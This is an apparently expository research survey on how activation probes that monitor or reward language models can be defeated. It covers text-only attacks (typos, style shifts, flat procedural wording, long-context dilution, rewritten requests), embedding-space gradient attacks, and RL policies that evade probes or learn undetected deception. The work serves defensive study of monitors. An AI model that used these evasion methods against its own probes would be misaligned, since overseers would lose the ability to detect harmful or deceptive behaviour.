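# Threat models for probes on a model's activations: text access, white-box gradients and policy training

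## What a probe is and who might attack it

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers to estimate whether some property holds, such as whether a user's request is harmful or the model's own answer is false. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their probes take less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to run a second language model on the same text. Google DeepMind now runs such probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

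Besides using probes as monitors, researchers have begun to use probe scores in training, to reinforce the answers that a probe rates well and discourage the others. In both roles, the score can stop tracking the property it is supposed to measure, and three kinds of adversary can cause this. An outsider can choose the text that the model receives. An attacker with deeper access can set the model's input vectors directly, usually using gradients (derivatives that give the direction in which a small change moves the score fastest). The third adversary is the model itself, when training adjusts it to improve the score. It is an adversary only in a technical sense, since nobody has to intend any harm.

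### From a token to a score

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each entry in the vocabulary, and it replaces each token with its vector, called the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from other positions in the text and adds the result to the vector at each position, so the vector for "bank" comes to reflect whether the passage is about rivers or loans. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer.

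An attacker who can only type text can choose among the stored embeddings but cannot use a vector that lies between them. Activations also depend on the model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations if the weights change. Most of the differences between the three adversaries follow from these two facts.

To build a probe, developers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations from one layer (Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle) and fit a classifier to the labels. This need not take much data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, fits its harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions. The simplest classifier is linear. Write h for an activation, w for a vector of the same length and b for a single number. The score is

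s(h) = w · h + b,

where w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A monitor flags the activation when s(h) exceeds a threshold t. Developers usually choose t by deciding how many false alarms they can live with: Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, set it where the probe flags 5% of the harmless cases in its validation data. The share of true cases above that threshold is the probe's recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

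A probe gives each token a score, so classifying a whole text requires combining the scores into one number. The plain linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' paper averages them. A short harmful passage in a long harmless document barely moves the mean, so their own designs take a maximum over tokens, or over short windows of tokens.

### The margin

Suppose an activation scores above the threshold. The smallest change that would bring it down to t has a simple formula. If δ is the change, the new score is

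w · (h + δ) + b = s(h) + w · δ,

so the change must satisfy w · δ = −(s(h) − t). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a vector of a given length can contribute here: w · δ is never below −||w|| ||δ||, where the double bars stand for length. It follows that

||δ|| ≥ (s(h) − t) / ||w||,

with equality when δ points exactly against w, that is, when δ = −(s(h) − t) w / ||w||². The right-hand side of the inequality is the margin. Geometrically, the points with score t form a flat surface at right angles to w, and the margin is the distance from h to that surface. The idea is older than language-model probes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the same projection to measure how easily image classifiers fail, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula for a threshold of zero.

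As a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and t = 2, and take the activation h = (3, 2). Its score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, which is 10 above the threshold. The length of w is 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2. The shortest shift to the threshold is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and lands on (1.8, 0.4), where the score is 5.4 + 1.6 − 5 = 2. Changing only the first coordinate would take a shift of length 3.33. A shift of any length along (4, −3), which is at right angles to w, does not change the score.

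The raw gap of 10 means little without ||w||. Multiplying w, b and t by 100 raises the gap to 1,000 but changes neither the decisions nor the margin, so raw gaps aren't comparable between probes whose weights are scaled differently. If the monitor averages scores over n tokens, a shift at one token counts for only 1/n, so moving the average through that token alone takes n times the margin. If the monitor takes the maximum, every score above the threshold has to come down. A curved boundary generally has no such closed form for the margin, and the linear formula holds only approximately, near the point where it is computed.

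The larger limitation is that the margin is a distance in activation space, and none of the three adversaries adds a vector directly to an activation. An outsider can only reach activations that some text produces, and there may be no text that produces h + δ, let alone one that still makes the same request. The margin is a lower bound on how far the activation has to move, but it doesn't measure how hard the activation is to move.

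### Monitors and rewards

When a probe is used as a monitor, all that matters about its score is whether it exceeds a threshold. In the usual arrangement, as Kramár and colleagues describe it, the system responds to a score above the threshold by running some mitigation instead of simply continuing to generate.

A reward is different because it can be a single number for a whole text, which does not show which words earned it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines reinforcement learning as learning in which an agent interacts with an environment and finds a policy that maximises its reward. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the texts it might write in answer to a prompt. Training samples some of those texts, a reward function gives each one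 a number, and an update to the weights (the policy gradient) makes the texts with higher numbers more probable. In their coding experiments, Wong and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of 16 prompts per step for 400 steps, which comes to 102,400 answers and as many rewards.

Left alone, this process can wander into strange text that happens to score well. The standard restraint is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from, training maximises

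average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts y that the policy writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression has a known form: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), with r(y) the reward.

That formula shows how much a small probe error can matter in training. Suppose a probe for falsehood scores two equally false answers 0.60 and 0.50 (the numbers are invented). A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.70 misses both, so the difference between the scores has no effect. If the reward is minus the score, however, the second answer earns 0.10 more than the first. With β = 0.05, training the policy all the way to the optimum multiplies its odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by exp(2), about 7.4. An error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally cancels out,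 but training amplifies unequal errors anywhere on the scale, including far below any threshold that a developer would have thought to test.

Some of the honesty that developers might credit to the detector comes from the penalty itself. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied β in reinforcement learning with a lie detector in the loop. When the detector caught around 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, about 90% of the trained models' responses were deceptive and went undetected; as β rose, deception fell towards zero. With a detector that caught around 90%, β made much less difference. A report that a policy stayed honest under a probe is therefore hard to interpret without the value of β. The penalty also compares only distributions over texts, so two models that write every text with the same probability have a divergence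 of zero, however different their activations are. In practice, a change in activations will often change the output too and incur some penalty, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

One system can use probes as both a monitor and a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own false claims. A first group of probes finds factual claims in the model's text and flags those whose estimated probability of being false passes 0.7. The model then chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Further probes estimate the probability that a retraction or correction dealt with the error, and the reward uses this probability as a graded value. With the 0.7 threshold, the monitor caught between 56% and 61% of false claims in the trained model's text, depending on the setting, and 85% to 88%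 of its flags were right. These figures are useful for evaluating a monitor, but evaluating a reward requires measuring whether the probe ranks competing answers to the same prompt correctly.

There are intermediate designs. Wong and colleagues compare a penalty proportional to the probe's score with a fixed penalty above the 5% threshold, and with discarding the flagged answers before the update. With a fixed penalty, the margin matters again, because the policy gets no further reward for lowering a score that is already under the threshold.

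### The parts of a threat model

A claim that a probe is robust is incomplete without a description of the adversary. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every proposed defence should come with a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, the claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, because an adversary with no limits can always win. For probes, it helps to divide capabilities into the kinds of change the adversary may make and the budget that limits the size or number of those changes.

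The attacker's goal determines what counts as success, and it can be narrower than causing any misclassification. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Similarly, an attack on a harmfulness probe succeeds when a harmful request both scores as benign and still gets a harmful answer from the model.

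Budgets come in two common forms. An evaluation can fix a maximum distance ε between the original and altered inputs and look for the worst error within it, or it can find the smallest distance at which an error occurs and average that over many inputs. For a linear probe, the margin above would be that smallest distance if the adversary could edit activations freely. Exact answers like this are rare. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst case is usually intractable, so evaluations report only what the best available attack achieved. Limiting the distance is also not always the right restriction. A malware author must preserve the program's behaviour, and an outsider attacking a probe must similarly preserve the input's meaning.

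Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the adversary knows about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers have little or none and may only be able to send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The usual advice to defenders is to follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works and to keep secret at most a small item that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A probe's vector w is easy to replace because refitting the probe takes little compute. But an adversary that receives the probe's scores may be able to extract w, and a policy in training receives thousands of scores.

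| Adversary | Goal | Knowledge | Permitted changes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only attacker | A harmful request that still works and scores below the threshold | Anything from nothing to the full weights | Tokens in the input | Tokens changed or added, number of queries, preservation of meaning |
| Embedding-space attacker | A low score for a harmful case, often as a worst-case test | Usually the weights, the probe and its gradients | Continuous vectors at input positions | Number of positions, distance moved, optimisation steps |
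| Policy in training | None of its own; each update favours higher reward | A reward for each sampled text, or gradients if the probe is part of the loss | The model's weights, and through them its texts and activations | Training steps, number of samples, KL penalty |

The policy fits this scheme awkwardly. Carlini and colleagues say a defence has to rule out unconstrained adversaries, such as an attacker who flips bits in a network's weights. But reinforcement learning changes the weights at every step, on the developer's instructions. The nearest capability in the NIST taxonomy is "model control", the power to modify a model's parameters.

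The table's columns for knowledge and permitted changes are separate axes, which people often merge when they talk loosely about "white-box" attackers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can compute every gradient in it but can still only send text when attacking a hosted copy. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to weights or data helps an attacker mount stronger attacks even without the power to modify them. A policy under ordinary reinforcement learning is close to the reverse case, since training may change every weight but returns only one number for each text the policy writes. Anyone ranking the three adversaries from weak to strong would therefore have to specify which axis they are using.

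This also affects how far results carry over from one adversary to another. Carlini and colleagues argue that small, mathematically tidy perturbations are worth studying because a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is persuasive for images, where the attacker can set the pixels, but they note that direct access to input features is an assumption that can fail in language modelling. Only an experiment with text can show whether a probe that fails when an attacker sets embeddings freely also fails when the attacker can only type.

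### Three ways a probe enters training

The probe's score on a text y is s₀(y) when the *starting* model reads the text, and s_θ(y) when the model *in training*, with current weights θ, reads it.

A frozen-copy reward uses s₀(y). The policy writes a text y, an unchanged copy of the starting model processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues built their reward this way as a precaution against a policy that learns to evade the probe. The score depends only on the text, so changing the policy's internals without changing the text cannot raise it. Semantic evasion remains possible, because the score can also improve when the policy moves to texts that the original probe already misjudged. Some preference-learning methods use a probe only to label pairs of texts as better and worse before training starts. The same reasoning applies to them, because later changes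 in the weights cannot affect the labels.

A live-probe reward uses s_θ(y), computed from the activations of the policy itself and entered into the reward as a plain number. This saves keeping a second model in memory, and Wong and colleagues regard it as the most realistic arrangement for large training runs. It also opens another route to a better score, as one can see by splitting the score in two:

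s_θ(y) = s₀(y) + [s_θ(y) − s₀(y)].

The term in brackets is representation drift, the part of the probe's score that comes from changed activations on identical text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe for cheating gives typical cheating answers a score of 0.9 before training. After training, the policy still cheats, and the probe scores the new answers 0.6 on the starting model's activations and 0.35 on the policy's own. Semantic evasion then accounts for a fall of 0.3 and drift for a further 0.25. This split relies on knowing that the policy still cheats. If it had stopped, the fall to 0.6 might be a real improvement.

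The third arrangement puts the probe into the loss and differentiates through it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay on the uses of interpretability in training, describes this as giving "strong gradient signals on how to break it". As the derivation of the margin shows, the derivative of s(h) with respect to h is w, and the shortest way across the threshold runs along −w. The gradient therefore gives that direction for every token, and the chain rule converts it into weight changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the loss for a single probe is the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + s(h)), where positive scores mean harmful or dishonest, plus a KL term that holds the model to its original behaviour on benign exchanges. The probe's part of the loss is zero for any token that scores −1 or lower, so it does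 not push that token's activations any further.

The word "frozen" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A frozen *copy* is a model whose weights stay fixed while it reads the policy's text. A frozen *probe*, as the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study uses the term, keeps its w and b fixed while it reads the activations of a model that is changing, so the model can still evade it through representation drift.

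## Attackers who can only change the text

A probe's score can change without an attacker, and an attack is only interesting if it has a larger effect than these ordinary changes. The smallest changes come from arithmetic. A server runs the model on batches whose size depends on traffic, often at a different numerical precision from the one the developers used when they saved activations for the probe, so identical text gives slightly different activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measures the effect on 768 probes of three architectures. The effect is harmless on the prompt, but during generation a rounding difference can change the next token, after which the two runs contain different text. On generated tokens, probe accuracy changed in 74% of the comparisons between configurations, by up to 2.35 percentage points, and the change grew with the share of text that had diverged.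 Where the tokens still matched, only 0.12% to 0.15% of the probe's decisions flipped. The accuracy changes therefore come from differences in the text, which people also often introduce by accident.

### Typos, and where the probe reads

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters in 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words with neighbouring letters on the keyboard. They compared the activations before and after at four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the altered token, the activation kept roughly the same length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. The paper's discussion places this rotation at the end of the message, but the measurements come from the typo itself. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which here is between 0.73R and 0.94R. For comparison, the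 activations at the end of two different prompts in Llama's last layer are only 34.6° apart on average.

The rotation fades quickly over later tokens. In Llama it drops below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, and the other two models show the same pattern. A letter swap ten tokens before the end of the message turned the final activation by only 4.7°. Replacing the closing question mark with a full stop, one token from the end, turned it by 7.9°, and a more unusual punctuation error in the same place turned it by 26.4°.

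Many probes read only the last token of the user's message. David and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind on Llama to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They then added small errors to each message, averaging 3.3 character edits and mostly near the end. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. Moving the threshold could not recover the loss.

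The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a more common summary of a probe's accuracy, fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over all such pairs, whereas recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on how the malicious prompts compare with the few highest-scoring benign ones.

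A small neural network, though more flexible than the linear probe, did no better at the same position. It lost 12.5 points, and the linear probe lost 12.0. Averaging over more positions did help, because a shift in the score at one of n tokens moves the average by only 1/n as much. In an invented example, if a slip near the end of a 200-token message lowers ten scores by 2 each, including the last, the last-token probe's score falls by 2 and the average falls by 0.1.

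The advantage disappears if slips are everywhere, because then most of the scores shift and, if they mostly shift the same way, averaging no longer shrinks the effect. David and colleagues tested this too, with a typo in every second word. These are the losses in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, in percentage points:

| What the probe reads | About three slips, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
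|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens, linear | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, neural network, then mean | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message goes from the best pooling rule to the worst. Attention and maximum pooling hold up better because they can rely on the tokens where the evidence survived. Pooling therefore makes probes robust only for some pooling rules and some changes to the text.

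Typos on that scale can also change the model's answer, which limits how much an attacker who wants a particular answer can damage the text. David and colleagues had a language model compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and altered prompts. In 94.6% of the pairs, the responding model had still understood the request. But the share of substantively equivalent responses was between 82% and 96% with a few slips, depending on the model and the type of prompt, and between 50% and 76% with typos in every second word.

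Training the last-token probe on messages with random slips cut its loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. A neater remedy uses the fading directly. The system appends a fixed passage of about 30 tokens to the user's message, reads the probe at the end of the passage, and discards the passage before the model answers. This cut the loss to 0.6 points. Nobody in the study tried to defeat the passage, though, so the figure is better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

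In the same paper, unfamiliar prompts lowered the probes' performance more than typos did. When the researchers held one whole dataset out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five kinds of probe, with no typos added.

### Style and surface wording

A prompt from an unfamiliar dataset differs from the training prompts in many ways at once, but Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, varied only the style. The paper tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes were trained on answers to factual questions, given under system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation) that asked for either honest or false answers. Each probe read the last token of the model's answer. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including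 pirate, formal academic, robotic and sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each.

Without a style instruction, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.993. Averaged over the eight styles, the AUROC was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. In the largest model, the AUROC did not exceed 0.544 for any style. Kumar's explanation is that the probe had learned incidental differences in wording between the honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models remove more of those differences because they follow a style instruction more faithfully.

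A second experiment in the paper makes the outlook for monitoring larger models less clear. Kumar retrained the probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models with added examples from four of the styles. On the other four styles, they reached 0.979 and 0.983. The paper also reports new results for probes trained without the added styles, which averaged 0.910 for the smaller model and 0.918 for the larger across all eight styles. These are far above the 0.759 and 0.485 in the first experiment. Kumar attributes the difference for the larger model to a change of layer, from 27 to 34, but doesn't explain the difference for the smaller one. The results still support the claim that style can hurt a narrowly trained probe, but the probe's failure on the 27-billion-parameter model may be mostly due to the choice of layer 27.

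It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers were correct, because the model had failed to lie when told to. The probes separated these from honest answers as well as they separated the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both groups. Kumar acknowledges that this is consistent with the probes having learned to recognise the instruction to lie. If so, an attacker who could change how the instruction looks without changing its meaning would be changing what the probes rely on.

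*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests whether probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can), sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. When the researchers filtered out such text, for example system prompts or the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On those models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, against 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, against 0.89. The sandbagging result is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. (These results are from the abstract of the ICML 2026 version.)

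Probes for malicious requests can also rely on particular words. *False Sense of Security* (2026) finds that simple counts of short word sequences perform about as well as these probes, and that the probes learn trigger words and the form of instructions. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowers AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe ranks benign prompts above malicious ones about nine times in ten, so the remaining words still carry information, with the sign reversed, although the abstract calls the drop a collapse. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested respond mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions.

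Deleting words is a good test of what a probe has learned, but it is only an attack if the remaining text still gets the attacker what they want. To find out how much freedom this requirement leaves the attacker, researchers have to search for texts that fool the probe and check that they keep the intended meaning.

### A language model as the tester

Blandfort and Graham (2025) automated such a search in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. They attacked a probe designed to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm, which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe on synthetic conversations and found that it performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. Blandfort and Graham rebuilt it for Llama-3.3-70B and set the alarm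 threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their version had an AUROC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data.

The tester was an ordinary prompted language model. It was told what the probe was meant to detect and given brief descriptions of the two classes, but it had no gradients and no access to the model's internals. In some runs it looked for high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss, and in others for harmless ones that would set it off. In each of 20 rounds it wrote five conversations. The probe classified them, and a second language model, the judge, decided whether a person would clearly regard each one as high-stakes. The tester was then told which conversations had succeeded, with a brief reason, and could use the full history when it wrote the next five.

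The success rates, as a percentage of the conversations that each tester wrote, were:

| Tester | Misses: first round | Misses: rounds 11–20 | Misses: all rounds | False alarms: first round | False alarms: rounds 11–20 | False alarms: all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 63.6 | 48.9 | 20.0 | 88.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 42.0 | 36.6 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 17.5 |
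| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Blandfort and Graham call these false-negative and false-positive rates, which can be confused with the usual meaning of those terms. Here, 75.6% is the success rate of a search for mistakes, so it doesn't mean that the probe flags three quarters of harmless conversations.

The improvement between rounds is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 succeeded in only two of its first 25 conversations (8%), which came from five runs of five. By the second half of a run, nearly two thirds of its attempts at a miss succeeded, so it had found something that worked repeatedly. The other models improved less, and their results varied widely from run to run. Gemma reached 78% in one search for misses and found none in two others. A developer who had run only one of those two searches would have concluded that the probe was sound.

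The tester also summarised its methods after each run, and the summaries show which types of text caused failures. The misses included administrative tasks with serious consequences, described in a flat procedural tone, and conversations that only hinted at a serious problem. The probe raised false alarms on dramatic subject matter that the text openly labelled as fiction or an exercise. McKenzie and colleagues had already found that certain trigger words and humour could mislead the probe, but the administrative pattern was new. These failures fit the studies of vocabulary. The probe responds to how alarming a conversation sounds, which usually matches how much is at stake.

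Some of the misses are debatable. For example, the judge counted trouble with updating a postal address on an investment account as high-stakes, but Blandfort and Graham disagreed. The judge was a version of GPT-5, so GPT-5 as a tester may have been better at guessing which borderline cases the judge would accept. That could explain part of GPT-5's lead over the other testers, but could hardly explain the rise from 8% to 64% within its own runs.

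In a further set of runs, on a weaker probe for Qwen3-8B, the conversation also had to fit one of five scenarios: medical, financial, mental health, illegal activity, or a misaligned AI agent talking to an employee. Without a scenario, GPT-5 succeeded in 85.0% of its attempts at a miss and 67.6% of its attempts at a false alarm. With one, it averaged 69.4% or 76.2% for misses and 27.9% or 31.8% for false alarms, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The tables differ mainly in their results for the medical scenario. Either way, the success rate fell much more for false alarms. It fell furthest with the misaligned agent, where only 3% of the attempts to write a harmless conversation that would set off the probe succeeded. The three smaller testers found misses at least as often with a scenario as without one. Blandfort and Graham suggest that a narrower task may have been easier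 for them. Each scenario figure comes from a single run, so the differences between scenarios are not very reliable.

The procedure gave the tester two freedoms that a real outsider would lack. The tester wrote the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, whereas a real user writes only their own messages. The tester could also choose any topic that the judge would accept. Someone who wants help with a particular cyberattack cannot switch to a question about university paperwork just because the probe doesn't work on that topic.

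### When the request has to stay the same

Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes against attacks that changed only the text. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a harmful request and had it write a new prompt with the same aim. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor did not flag the new prompt and the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This ruled out rewrites that avoided being flagged by becoming harmless.

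With the first version of the rewriting instructions, 20% of single attempts succeeded, and automated improvement of those instructions raised this to 26%. The researchers also let the attacker try up to ten times in a row, telling it after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer. They ran this 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first attempt. If M of N first attempts succeed on a request, then T independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

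1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

Summed over the requests, blind repetition had a higher success rate than feedback for every T above 1. When the attacker could also see examples of successes and failures from other runs, feedback did better than blind repetition, but by a negligible margin.

In Blandfort and Graham's results, by contrast, GPT-5's success rate per conversation rose steeply. GPT-5's freedom to choose what to write about probably explains much of the difference. Once a tester discovers that a flat tone works, it can write a hundred flat conversations about whatever suits that tone. An attacker with a fixed request has to make the lesson fit that request. The attacker also has to get past the model's own refusals, and knowing the probe's weak spots doesn't help with that. The models and probes differ too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

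The number of attempts also matters. If every request had a 20% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of requests. Real requests vary in difficulty, so with the same 20% average the share would be lower, because many successes would be repeats on easy requests. Even so, a success rate per attempt means little without a limit on attempts.

Much of the paper is about changes that need no cleverness at all, and length is the most dramatic. The probes trained on short prompts, and the researchers then hid harmful requests among pages of code in prompts that mostly ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99.1% of them. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9%. Its score is

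Σ_j a_j (v · y_j), with a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ_k exp(q · y_k),

where y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and q and v are learned vectors. (The full version adds up several such terms, called heads.) The weights a_j always add up to 1, so every extra token takes some weight from the harmful ones. Suppose that one harmful token has 1,000 times the raw weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 500 tokens it gets two thirds of the total, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it gets about a tenth of one per cent.

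Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this by taking the highest value of v · y_j over all tokens for each head and adding up the results. It missed only 0.4% of the long-context attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. With a maximum, a longer text offers more chances for one harmless token to score high by accident. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

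A better pooling rule can mostly solve the problem of length, but not that of rewriting. The selected probe missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42.5% of the rewritten requests. On a collection of publicly known jailbreaks (changes to a prompt that get round a model's safety training), it missed only 2.4%, while the averaging linear probe missed 70.5%. Its good result on known jailbreaks was therefore almost no guide to how it handled new wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted to act as classifiers, also missed many of the rewritten requests (20.7% and 33.9%).

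### What typing can reach

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 20 million ways to replace one token in a 200-token message and about 10^21 ways to replace three. The set of possible inputs is finite but too large to search exhaustively. A single typo can move an activation by most of its own length, so the attacker's main difficulty is moving it in the right direction. The shortest route across a linear probe's threshold runs along −w, the negative of the probe's weight vector, and there may be no token change that moves the activation in nearly that direction. Without the model's weights, an attacker can't use gradients to choose among tokens and has to guess.

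Most of those inputs are also useless to the attacker, because they no longer make the same request. The strictness of this limit depends on the attacker's goal. An attack using a harmful request succeeds only if the model still gives a harmful answer, as in Kramár and colleagues' experiments. Causing false alarms is easier in this respect, since any harmless text will do. If the probe reads the model's answer, as in Kumar's study, the attacker has even less control, because they can influence the activations only through what the model writes.

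When a service withholds an answer, the attacker learns at most that something blocked it, which may have been the model's own refusal rather than the probe. Even if a test reports success or failure every time, each report carries at most one bit of information, so a hundred reports could not determine the signs of the several thousand entries in w, let alone their sizes. But GPT-5 only needed to find a regularity that it could put into words, such as the effect of a procedural tone, which is much easier than recovering w.

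This is also why more varied training data helps, as it did with typos and styles. A developer can add examples to fill any gap that an attacker can describe. It is harder to say how long the attacker would take to find the next gap. Blandfort and Graham left it to future work to retrain on the failures they had found.

A second monitor can also make the attacker's task harder. Kramár and colleagues recommend letting the probe decide alone only when its score is extreme, and passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a prompted Gemini model. An attacker then has to push the score below the lower of two thresholds, which they cannot see, or land between the two and get past Gemini as well. This reduced the overall error on their test data, but they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

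## Attackers who control embeddings or see gradients

An attacker who sets the input vectors directly can use any vector the computer can represent, not just the embeddings stored for the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Stanislav Fort, 2023) estimates how much control this gives by comparing the number of bits the attacker sets in the input with the number they control in the output.

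### Fort's counting argument

In Fort's set-up, the attacker sets the vectors of the first a tokens and uses gradients to adjust them until the model continues with t particular tokens, chosen in advance. The longest continuation that the attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of vectors, and in some cases reached about 1,000 tokens. The full law is

t_max = κ f a / n,

where f is the fraction of each vector's entries that the attacker may change, and n is the number of contexts, each with its own target continuation, in which the same change has to work. With full control and a single context, f and n are both 1, and every extra vector adds κ tokens to the text that the attacker can dictate.

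The constant κ depends on the model:

κ = d p / (χ log₂ V).

Here d is the number of entries in a vector, p is the number of bits that store each entry, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. One vector therefore holds dp bits, and it takes log₂ V bits to pick out one token. Fort calls χ the attack resistance, which is the number of input bits the attacker uses to control each output bit. If each input bit controlled one output bit, χ would be 1.

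With d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, one vector has 16 × 512 = 8,192 bits, so there are 2^8192 possible vectors. (The paper gives 2^2048 at one point, which doesn't match its own numbers.) Choosing one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so one vector holds as many bits as 525 tokens. With χ = 20, controlling that vector would let the attacker fix about 26 tokens of output.

Everything in this calculation except χ is known before any experiment, so the law's empirical content is in χ. Fort's main result is that χ stays between about 16 and 25, in a study of models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The study found this near-constancy only within Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, where individual values run from 15.0 to 25.0. The value for Microsoft's Phi-1 was 49.

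Fort also tested an attacker who could only swap whole tokens. This attacker had to substitute about 8 tokens to control one token of output, while the attacker who sets vectors needed only about 1/24 of one token's activations, and so had 192 times as much leverage per position. Eight tokens carry about 125 bits (8 × 15.6), or 8 input bits per output bit. With the vector size in the example, 1/24 of a vector is 341 bits, or about 22 input bits per output bit. The token attack was therefore somewhat more efficient per bit, and the attacker who sets vectors was stronger because each position gave them over 500 times as many bits to work with. Fort takes the broadly similar ratios of input bits to output bits as support for the idea that adversarial attacks come from a mismatch between the sizes of the input and output spaces.

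### What later experiments changed

Researchers studying compression have since measured the same capacity more thoroughly. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised input vectors until a model with fixed weights reproduced a given text. One vector could encode up to 1,568 tokens, and capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens, or 448 each. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt every test text from one optimised vector, while smaller models did worse.

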